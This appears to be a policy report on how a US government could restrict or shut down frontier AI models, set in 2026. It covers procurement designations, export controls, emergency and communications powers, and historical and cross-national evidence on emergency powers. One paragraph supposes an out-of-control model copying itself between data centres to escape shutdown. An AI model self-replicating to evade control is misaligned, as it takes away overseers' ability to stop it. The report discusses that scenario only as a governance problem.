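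The military's procurement statute lets officials exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems through that supplier. It is disputed whether a company creates that kind of risk by openly refusing to permit certain uses of its product. Even before the deadline passed, Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a security risk while threatening to use a law that presupposed the military could not do without the company.

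A designation cannot switch off a model, but it takes away customers, which can seriously damage a company that depends on government work or whose other customers do. It is also a warning to competitors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and infers that OpenAI had taken note.

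The preliminary injunction that Anthropic won did not settle the case, and the Center for American Progress wrote in August that the administration was still fighting in federal court to apply the designation. The case nevertheless shows that a court can quickly restrain a president who uses an old law in a new way. That protection may be narrow, because a company would find retaliation harder to prove if officials gave a plausible security reason and kept the evidence secret.

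### Export controls and the June directive

Export controls apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of certain goods or technology. Its "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

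How far the government can go against an AI developer under this law depends on what exactly it controls. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But Claude's users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including researchers needed to fix a dangerous flaw.

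Commerce could instead try to control what a model writes. Its regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Instructions for an attack might qualify, and Commerce could then require Anthropic to keep them from foreign users. But that would not obviously justify cutting those users off from every other answer. To do that, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, or make the doubtful claim that any remote use of a model is an export.

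A company has little chance to test these arguments in court. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute that lets judges review the actions of federal agencies. The company would have to argue mainly that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the Act.

The government had used this law on AI before, but almost entirely to restrict chips. The Commerce Department had sent companies letters requiring licences, effective immediately, to export advanced chips to China. The Biden administration also briefly put model weights on the control list, in a rule that Trump rescinded after returning to office.

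The events that led to the June directive began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing but called for a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce sent the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

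The public knows the government's reasons mainly from David Sacks, who presented the directive as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said that the government had known about the vulnerabilities before the release and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the directive did little to improve security, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other such models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark is evidence of hostility within the government. But Commerce issued the directive, and officials who disliked Anthropic could still have found a real flaw in its model. By July 1 Anthropic had restored both models, and no court had ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

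The directive's legal scope was also narrower than its effect. By Anthropic's account, it did not forbid Americans to use Fable, so a developer that checked its customers' passports might have kept serving Americans throughout. Export law therefore does not give the president a general power to shut down a model.

### Emergency powers over trade and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also requires a foreign connection. A president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could forbid Americans to do business with a Chinese AI developer, or forbid an American developer to serve named foreign customers, but would struggle to use the act against an American company serving only Americans.

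Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Neither Biden nor Trump has publicly used the Act to switch off an American model.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let a president ban trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer whose model produces text could also invoke the exemption, although it does not cover some material under export control. The Supreme Court has since read the Act narrowly in rejecting Trump's emergency tariffs.

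Section 706 of the Communications Act looks more like a shutdown power. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close any "facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control, in return for fair compensation. For radio stations, the president can instead proclaim some other national emergency. Franklin Roosevelt used his powers under the section after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

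Congress wrote the section for telephones, telegraphs and radio. The Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, which probably covers the cables that connect a data centre to its users. It less clearly covers the computers inside, because running a model is different from transmitting a message. Closing the connections would isolate a model, but it would also cut off every other customer in the building.

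Senator Joseph Lieberman and his co-sponsors used section 706 to defend their 2010 "internet kill switch" bill. They argued that the president already had this broad power over networks, and that their bill would give him a more precise one for cyberattacks. The bill failed, and the old power remained in force. Supporters of prepared capacity warn about this kind of outcome, but no president is publicly known to have used section 706 to shut down the internet since then.

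### Licensing without a licensing law

A president may not need to order a shutdown if he can make a developer fear one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, argues that his administration now has an informal licensing system for frontier models. In its view, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public, although Congress has authorised none of this.

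Its best evidence is OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the directive, the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

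Given Altman's statement, OpenAI probably would not have chosen the delay on its own. It may have feared an export order, but it also had government contracts and may have shared the officials' concern. Even so, a developer that has watched the government cut off a rival's model cannot treat a request from officials as entirely voluntary, whatever they intended.

In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14,409 had called for, but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies receive the same treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but with the framework unpublished, the Democrats might never find out if it did.

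The centre nevertheless wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. It concedes that the June directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. A president would have to disclose any restriction and allow a court to review it, whatever law he relied on, and Congress might be able to override it. Because these safeguards would also cover export orders, they would be harder to evade than limits written only into a new AI statute. Congress could enact them without creating any new power.

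### Two readings of the June directive

Supporters of prepared capacity argue that the officials who issued the directive had no suitable law to use. Anthropic had no public standard for how dangerous a model had to be before the government could restrict it, or for what would persuade officials to lift the restriction. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government have the power to block models that a third-party assessment found to present "unacceptable risks", together with protection against political favouritism. Under such a statute, the government would have needed an outside assessment of Fable before it could act. Amodei has an interest in how the government regulates his company, but he was proposing to give it a power that many critics would deny it.

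Opponents of advance powers can reply that the government had prepared in this case, but for a different purpose. The Commerce Department had a broad export law and a fast procedure that it had used against the chip trade with China, and officials used both against an American company's chatbot. Opponents can argue that a law Congress passes against runaway AI in 2027 could have an equally unexpected target in 2035.

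The directive was both improvised and a use of a standing power, and the disagreement is about which of these caused the harm. A bounded statute should help if the cause was the lack of a suitable AI law. If the cause was the breadth of the export law, Congress should narrow that law, and a new statute would help only if it were much harder to use beyond its intended purpose.

The directive cannot settle this, because Congress had not given officials a limited alternative to use or ignore. The voluntary framework Trump had ordered did not yet exist, and it would not have let them compel Anthropic. The public also does not know how serious the flaw in Fable was, so the claim that the directive was an abuse remains unproved. And because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the government, its treatment may be a poor guide to how officials would treat a company they had no quarrel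 with.

The events of June also did not test how a government would handle an AI system out of control. Sacks described a tool that attackers might use, and its developer could switch it off at any time. If a model were instead copying itself between data centres in Virginia and Ohio, export law would do little to stop copies that stayed in the country, and excluding the developer from federal contracts would do nothing. The president could use IEEPA only against a foreign threat. He or she might have to proclaim a threat of war and disconnect whole buildings under section 706. Congress could therefore forbid officials to use export law to cut off access to American models without making the country less able to handle that emergency. The ban would need an exception for cases such as a foreign government trying to steal a model's weights.

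## What history shows about prepared and improvised emergency powers

Earlier crises offer some evidence on the questions that the June 2026 directive left open. If the prepared-capacity argument is right, the powers governments improvise will tend to be broader than those legislators wrote beforehand. The loaded-weapon argument implies that governments will use prepared powers more often simply because they have them.

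### The order of February 1942

President Roosevelt already had a prepared power when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allowed a president to detain nationals of a hostile country during a declared war or an invasion. The FBI had lists of people to arrest, and within days its agents had seized more than a thousand Japanese immigrants.

The army wanted to remove American citizens as well, which the 1798 law did not permit. Attorney General Francis Biddle resisted until February 17, 1942, when War Department officials brought a draft order to a meeting at his house and he gave way. Roosevelt signed it as Executive Order 9066 two days later. It applied to "any or all persons", required neither a hearing nor individual suspicion, and had no end date. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people, roughly two thirds of them citizens.

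When Congress backed the order with criminal penalties in March, Senator Robert Taft called the bill the "sloppiest" criminal law he had ever seen, but both houses passed it by voice vote.

The improvised power was far broader than the prepared one, as supporters of prepared capacity would expect. But the prepared power did not prevent the improvisation, because the government used the 1798 law to its limits and then went beyond it. Supporters could reply that the old law did not cover citizens, and that a limited power over them might have satisfied the army. Congress enacted a power of that kind eight years later.

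### The detention law of 1950

The Emergency Detention Act was part of the Internal Security Act of 1950, an anti-communist law. *Drafting the Emergency Detention Act* recounts that Congress passed it by an overwhelming majority over President Truman's veto. The president could declare an "internal security emergency" in the event of "war, invasion, or insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy", as quoted in Densho Encyclopedia's *Repeal of Title II of the Internal Security Act of 1950*. The Attorney General could then detain anyone he had reasonable ground to believe would probably commit espionage or sabotage.

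The Act entitled detainees to a preliminary hearing before an executive officer, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Attorney General could withhold information that would identify special agents. These protections were weak because officials could lock people up on a prediction and keep some of the evidence secret. Even so, the Act required grounds for suspecting each person, which Executive Order 9066 did not.

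The government prepared six camps for use under the Emergency Detention Act. In 1952 the director of the Bureau of Prisons testified that the Justice Department was spending $750,000 a year to keep places ready for up to 15,000 people, according to *Significance of the Emergency Detention Act in Postwar Civil Liberties*. The camps stayed on stand-by until funding ended in 1957, and no president invoked the Act.

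Five presidents had this power over 21 years that included two wars and serious urban riots, and none used it. That is evidence against the claim that officials will use a power because it is ready. But Congress declared neither war, and nobody invaded, so the situation the Act was written for never arose. We therefore can't tell from its history whether the trigger restrained presidents or whether none of them wanted to use the power.

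Officials already had looser detention plans, and the Act did not replace them. In July 1950, two months before the Act passed, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had proposed suspending habeas corpus and detaining about 12,000 people. The Justice Department had its own secret detention plan, for which the FBI kept a list called the Security Index. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, found in 1976 that the department had told the FBI to disregard the Act and continue with the existing programme. The FBI chose names by broader standards than the Act allowed, and by the end of 1954 the index listed about 26,000 people, many more than the camps could hold.

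Congress had granted a limited power, but officials kept planning to use a broader one. This is stronger evidence against the prepared-capacity argument than the unused camps are against the loaded-weapon argument, although the secret plan was never carried out either. An exclusivity clause would have made the plan plainly illegal, but enforcing the clause would have required someone outside the department to know about the plan.

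In the late 1960s, rumours that the government would use the camps against Black activists and antiwar protesters helped a repeal campaign led by Japanese Americans. President Nixon signed the repeal on September 25, 1971, and remarked that no president had used the law, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. The new statute barred imprisoning or detaining a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". So a legislature can take back an emergency power, although no agency depended on this one and its supporters had no record of success to cite. The FBI, however, kept its list until 1976 under a new name, the Administrative Index.

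### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department had sent Congress its proposals about a week after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee approved one version unanimously, but House leaders replaced it with a broader text. The final bill passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

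Many provisions of the Patriot Act had been proposed before the September 11 attacks. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for looser rules on roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another, but Congress left them out of its 1996 terrorism law. In 2000 the administration proposed extending the rules on recording dialled telephone numbers to the internet. Members of Congress had also introduced money-laundering bills that resembled a large part of the Act.

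Officials therefore improvised partly from old proposals. Supporters of prepared capacity can argue that agencies will have drafts ready for the next crisis whether or not Congress has written any limits. Opponents can answer that Congress refused some of these powers in the 1990s and so kept officials from having them for several years. Congress granted those powers after the attacks, so its earlier refusal is weak evidence that a country can avoid a power indefinitely by declining to create it.

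The Act let the Attorney General detain a foreigner whom he certified as a terrorism suspect, but within seven days he had to begin deportation proceedings, bring criminal charges or release the person. Officials did not use this power for about 18 years. For most of the detentions that Cole criticised, they relied on ordinary immigration law, which let them hold people without that certification. Many of those arrests came before the Act passed, but officials continued to prefer immigration law afterwards. This is the clearest American example of officials choosing an older, looser law over a new, more demanding one.

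Congress attached a sunset of December 31, 2005, to 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, but not to the detention power, the rules on money laundering, or the provision that let agents search a home and tell the owner later. Agents went on to use that last provision mostly in drug cases. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent and gave the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, a new expiry date. It renewed those two repeatedly, let them lapse for a day in 2015, restored them with changes, and let them expire in March 2020. Officials could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier.

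The business-records provision changed most in use. A 1998 law had let the FBI obtain records about suspected foreign agents from a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car-rental firms. The PATRIOT Act extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone and no longer required that the records concern a suspected agent. In 2006 the government persuaded a secret court that the provision covered nearly all Americans' telephone records. The public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the provision had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end bulk collection a few weeks later.

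This history supports the fears that emergency powers will persist and be turned to new purposes, but the power that persisted was improvised. Supporters of prepared capacity can argue that Congress would have written it more carefully in calm times, and the 1998 law, which Congress did write in calm times, was much narrower.

In these three cases, the government made wide use of the two powers it improvised and never used the detention law that Congress had prepared. This doesn't show that preparation made the difference, because the 1942 order and the PATRIOT Act followed devastating attacks, and no comparable crisis arose while the 1950 law was in force. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the crisis.

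### Whether easier powers lead to more emergencies

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, the economists whose counts of unlawful emergencies were used in the earlier comparison, have done much of the research comparing emergency powers across many countries. About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for a state of emergency, a period in which the executive gains power and citizens lose some rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt give these rules two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how easily the executive can declare an emergency, based on whose consent is needed and how many grounds are allowed. The second measures how much power the executive then gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

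Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, examined the years from 1985 to 2014, when at least 137 countries had a state of emergency. Governments that could declare one easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, found that ease also led to more declarations in a group of mostly autocratic countries facing terrorism. Both results support the claim that officials use a power more when it is easier to use. They also suggest that a legislature can reduce use by requiring other people's consent, as Ackerman proposed.

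The pandemic let researchers compare governments facing the same disease at nearly the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency over it. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) followed 158 countries day by day and estimated what made a declaration more likely, controlling for national income, population, hospital beds and other factors. This time, how easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference, but how much power it would gain by declaring one made a large difference. In their main estimate, a country that scored 0.1 higher on powers had about 2.3 times the odds of declaring on a given day, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 3.3.

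The economists estimate that a doubling of recorded infections roughly doubled the odds that a government declared an emergency. Governments therefore appear to have responded to the disease as well as to the powers a declaration would give them. The economists conclude that governments acted to maximise their power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their own estimates contradict the claim about severity.

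They also asked whether governments that could already rule by decree had less need to declare an emergency. Based on the share of governments that declared one, the answer differed between democracies and autocracies.

| Type of government | Power to rule by decree | Declared, where an emergency adds few powers | Declared, where an emergency adds many powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Weak | 79% | 79% |
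| Democracies | Strong | 41% | 60% |
| Autocracies | Weak | 18% | 57% |
| Autocracies | Strong | 45% | 20% |

Democracies with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, consistent with leaders treating the two as substitutes. India imposed a strict national lockdown by decree without declaring an emergency or involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. Autocracies showed no consistent pattern. Where declaring an emergency added few powers, autocracies with strong decree powers declared emergencies more often.

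A leader in a democracy who has a convenient decree power can use it instead of declaring a formal emergency, and so avoid the controls that come with one. This substitution suggests that a new AI statute would not displace older laws merely by existing. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Indian governments under Narendra Modi have used both routes, invoking formal emergency powers in states that the opposition governed and issuing so many presidential orders that the orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

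Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) reported that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, which seems to support preparation directly. But the comparison is descriptive, so other differences between the countries may explain it. The summary of a later version, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024), repeats the other main results but omits this one.

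More importantly, the countries without constitutional provisions had also prepared for emergencies. They usually declared them under ordinary statutes, as the United States does. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of preparation. If the difference is real, it favours rules that a legislature cannot easily change. A statute on AI emergencies would belong to the group with more declarations.

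### What governments do with the powers

Frequent use of emergency powers would matter less if they saved lives, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found more deaths from natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. Their study covered 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, and adjusted for the number of people each disaster affected. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. Those countries also saw more repression after serious disasters.

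The economists infer that governments exploit disasters for their own purposes. But the link between generous emergency powers and disaster deaths was about as strong when a government had declared no emergency as when it had. If using the powers caused the deaths, the link should appear mainly where governments had declared an emergency. A generous emergency clause may instead be a sign of a government that handles disasters badly. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. For earthquakes and floods in countries where declaring an emergency is very easy, they imply that 15 percent of the people affected die, though a flood can affect millions and kill very few.

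The evidence on terrorism is similar. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found substantially more repression after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, perhaps because the powers did not work or because governments declare emergencies where they have reason to expect more attacks. In the study of the Muslim world, repression after terrorist events increased more where the constitution gave the executive more discretion.

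Evidence that governments abused emergency powers during the pandemic is mixed. *This time is different?* counts 132 acts against journalists, including arrests and new restrictions on reporting, and warns that governments may misuse their emergency powers in this way. But governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to act against journalists than other governments. Among autocracies, 52 percent of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with limited powers. Democracies showed no clear difference.

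Governments with broad emergency powers also seem more likely to act illegally. In their 2026 study of the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt found unlawful behaviour more likely where the constitution's emergency provisions were more permissive. This is surprising, because a government with generous powers has less need to break the law. More surprisingly, unlawful behaviour was also more likely where the rule of law was better, perhaps because countries with strong courts have more rules for a government to break. In the earlier study of 853 declarations, Bjørnskov and colleagues likewise found unlawful emergencies more likely where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds.

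These findings support a narrow trigger, but the same research gives less support to outside approval. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some governments skipped the second vote. An added safeguard can therefore increase recorded violations even if it stops some emergencies, because a government breaks the rule by acting alone only where approval is required.

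Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether written rules help. In 1996 the political scientist Christian Davenport found less repression where a constitution contained an emergency clause, which supports preparation. In 2004 Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found more abuse where such clauses constrained the executive more tightly. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, studied laws against terrorism and found that the attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional limits, drove governments' responses. If that holds for AI, both sides overstate how much the statute matters.

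### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied a larger harm, the loss of democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* estimated that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under an emergency. A year earlier, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) had put the figure at 59 percent for the same 60 democracies and years. A change of that size suggests that the result depends noticeably on how it is estimated.

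Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes how the two researchers used country experts' judgments to identify 54 cases of substantial democratic decline or breakdown, and combined these with records of declared emergencies. They also allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Of the democracies where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent went on to collapse.

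The 75 percent figure is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still not lead to erosion. The researchers' main example is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdogan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000. Turkey's emergency powers clearly helped him, but a leader who has just survived a coup might have attacked his opponents under any legal system.

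Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the difficulty in the title of their first edition, which compared an emergency to a fever that may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay on how terrorism might damage democracy, tentatively blames the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics more than emergency powers. If this is right, the trained institutions in an emergency AI capacity deserve as much suspicion as the legal authority.

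### The selection problem

All these studies face a selection problem, because countries that adopt or use emergency powers already differ from those that do not, and this can distort the results. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to weaken democracy. Half of those 20 democracies erode, as do a tenth of the other 80, whether or not their leaders declare an emergency. If 16 of the 20 leaders who want to weaken democracy declare an emergency, and 20 of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 36 democracies with emergencies will erode (28 percent), compared with 8 of the 64 without (12.5 percent). Democracies under an emergency would erode more than twice as often even though the emergencies had no effect.

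Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing countries of similar wealth, region and type of government. In the disaster study, Bjørnskov and Voigt also found no tendency for countries exposed to more disasters to write more generous emergency clauses. But they could not measure everything that might produce both a generous clause and a high death toll, such as a tradition of rulers who treat the state as their own property.

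Selection also affects the American cases. Congress wrote the Emergency Detention Act for a communist uprising that never came, but it passed the PATRIOT Act in response to a successful attack. Improvised powers may look broad partly because they respond to surprises, which frighten people more than the dangers legislators imagined and prepared for.

The statistical studies mostly compare generous emergency powers with modest ones. They give moderate support to keeping any prepared power small, which favours a bounded AI statute over a broad one. They provide much less evidence on whether a bounded power is better than having none, because no study compares two similar governments facing the same crisis, one with a bounded power and the other without. Even in the pandemic, governments without a formal emergency power usually had decrees or health laws to use.

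In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt call for restricting emergency provisions rather than abolishing them. They propose fixed time limits, review by judges afterwards, and a rule that any law passed during an emergency lapses when the emergency ends unless parliament passes it again in the ordinary way. Under such a rule, Congress would have had to debate the whole PATRIOT Act again, including the parts that had no sunset.

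### How far these cases resemble an AI shutdown

A general state of emergency can affect a whole population and let a government censor its critics or close parliament. An order suspending one AI model does none of these things, so the estimates of repression and democratic decline probably overstate what a narrow AI statute would do. Those estimates would be more relevant if the statute let officials decide what models may tell people.

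Mass detention needs guards, buildings and money. The detention camp programme of the 1950s declined when Congress stopped funding it. A statute authorising officials to suspend AI models would cost the government almost nothing to keep, because the developers would maintain the equipment, so it could remain in force for decades without anyone having to defend its cost.

The PATRIOT Act's business-records provision is a closer match. Officials ordered a few large companies to hand over telephone records and keep the orders secret. They could stretch that power for seven years because customers' telephones worked as usual. Users notice at once when a popular model is shut down, so a shutdown is harder to hide than surveillance. But they would be much less likely to notice if an official threatened a shutdown to make a developer change how its model answers.

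## Whether legal limits on emergency powers hold

A bounded power over AI is worth having only if later officials stay within its limits. Congress tried to limit presidents' standing emergency powers in 1976, and the fifty years since then show how well those limits have worked.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were still in force. Becky Little's article for the History Channel lists Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, one Truman declared, and two of Richard Nixon's. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also set rules for future emergencies.

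The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes the procedure under the National Emergencies Act. A president declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation and publishing it, and must name the statutes he means to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it earlier. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

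The Act does not define an emergency, so it sets no real condition for declaring one. It grants no powers itself, but a declaration unlocks powers in other laws, and Goitein counts 137 such provisions. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026), a fellow at an environmental law centre, writes that nearly 100 of them have no meaningful condition except the declaration. One of these provisions waives the limits on how a president may direct investment in industry under the Defense Production Act. Diamond points out that a court reviewing such a waiver would have almost no legal standard to apply.

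### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act's main safeguard was a legislative veto. The two houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed this safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case in which the House had overturned an executive decision to let a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress could overturn such decisions only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

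Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so 34 senators can keep one going. In the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could end one. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Congress ended only one of them by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

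The difficulty of ending an emergency can even be a reason to declare one. The Blaze's *Trump has media and left panicking over election national emergency threat* (2026) describes an interview in which the broadcaster Wayne Allyn Root urged Trump to declare an emergency over elections. Root argued that, because of *Chadha*, only a two-thirds vote in both houses could overturn it. Trump replied that "stranger things have happened". Root was right about Congress, but he exaggerated, because courts can still strike down actions that no statute permits.

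*Chadha* is also a warning to anyone drafting an AI statute. The Court struck down the legislative veto but left in place the powers that some members had accepted because they could veto their use. A drafter could guard against this by adding a clause ending the power to suspend AI models if a court strikes down one of its main limits.

### Fifty years of renewals

Presidents still have to renew each emergency every year, and they routinely do. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. About half are more than ten years old, based on the Brennan Center's list of 24 declared before mid-2016 that presidents were still renewing. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the substantive measures under an emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again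 in May 2026.

In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that Bush had declared three days after the September 11 attacks. Bush had also introduced financial sanctions in a companion order. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that nobody had decided to make the sanctions system permanent, but that letting it lapse was "unthinkable". Nobody wrote the order with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind. According to the article, reports have found no evidence that Congress properly carries out its six-monthly reviews.

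Most of these emergencies support sanctions on particular foreigners, and many members of Congress would probably vote to keep them. Their age is therefore weak evidence of abuse. But a deadline hardly restrains the president if he can meet it by publishing a notice.

Some emergencies have lapsed because no president renewed them, as seems to have happened with the one over the 2009 influenza pandemic. But a lapse may not last. An emergency over Iran technically expired for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and the government continued it anyway. Trump's 2020 emergency over the security of the power grid also appears to have lapsed after he left office. He declared a new one in August 2026 with the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

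### The rise in use since 2025

Between 1981 and January 2025, presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The number had begun to rise before Trump's second term. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* gives 12 for Obama's eight years, 13 for Trump's first term and 11 for Biden's four years. In the 19 months since returning to office, Trump has declared at least 12, about four times the long-run rate. Nine came in the first eight months, so the pace has slowed.

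Presidents have also begun declaring different kinds of emergency. Goitein finds only five declarations before 2019 that did not use IEEPA, the law on economic threats from abroad, and all five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Diamond counted executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency but do not use IEEPA, and found that Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any earlier president this century had in a whole presidency. The count is rough because it depends on a single word and leaves out emergency actions by agencies.

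Diamond's best example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Trump said the country was producing too little energy. Officials used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to stop wind projects that would have added to the supply.

Congress did not change the Act's limits in these years, so the increase came from how a president chose to use the Act. This is good evidence for the inheritance argument. But supporters of prepared capacity can fairly reply that these powers were never bounded, because the Act lets the president alone decide what counts as an emergency and whether to renew it.

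### Steel and tariffs

Courts have been better than Congress at stopping presidents, at least when a president claims a power that no statute grants. President Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* on June 2 by six votes to three. It held that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike.

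*Learning Resources v. Trump* took much longer. On February 1, 2025, Trump used IEEPA to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, after declaring emergencies mainly over illicit drugs. On April 2 he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that on February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts answered that regulating does not usually include taxing, that none of the eight other verbs in the same clause concerns raising revenue, and that when Congress means to grant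 the power to tax, it does so expressly.

The ruling came 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs and 324 days after he announced the worldwide ones. Lower courts had already ruled against him, but they put their rulings on hold during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court did not say whether importers would get their money back.

Trump ended the tariffs and then proclaimed new ones under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no earlier president had used for tariffs either. His government had told an appeals court that section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The June order against Anthropic raised the worry that a president could switch between statutes in the same way under an AI law. But section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, so the ruling did push him from a power he had treated as unlimited to one with limits.

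In both cases the Court decided what the law permitted without having to decide whether there was an emergency. Diamond notes that courts often treat that as a political question and decline to answer it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Roberts suggested in *Learning Resources* that courts should be sceptical when presidents rely on alleged emergencies to take over powers reserved for Congress. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. One of them, Justice Neil Gorsuch, came close to the loaded-weapon argument in his own opinion. He warned that unless courts demand clear authorisation, powers given to the executive "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

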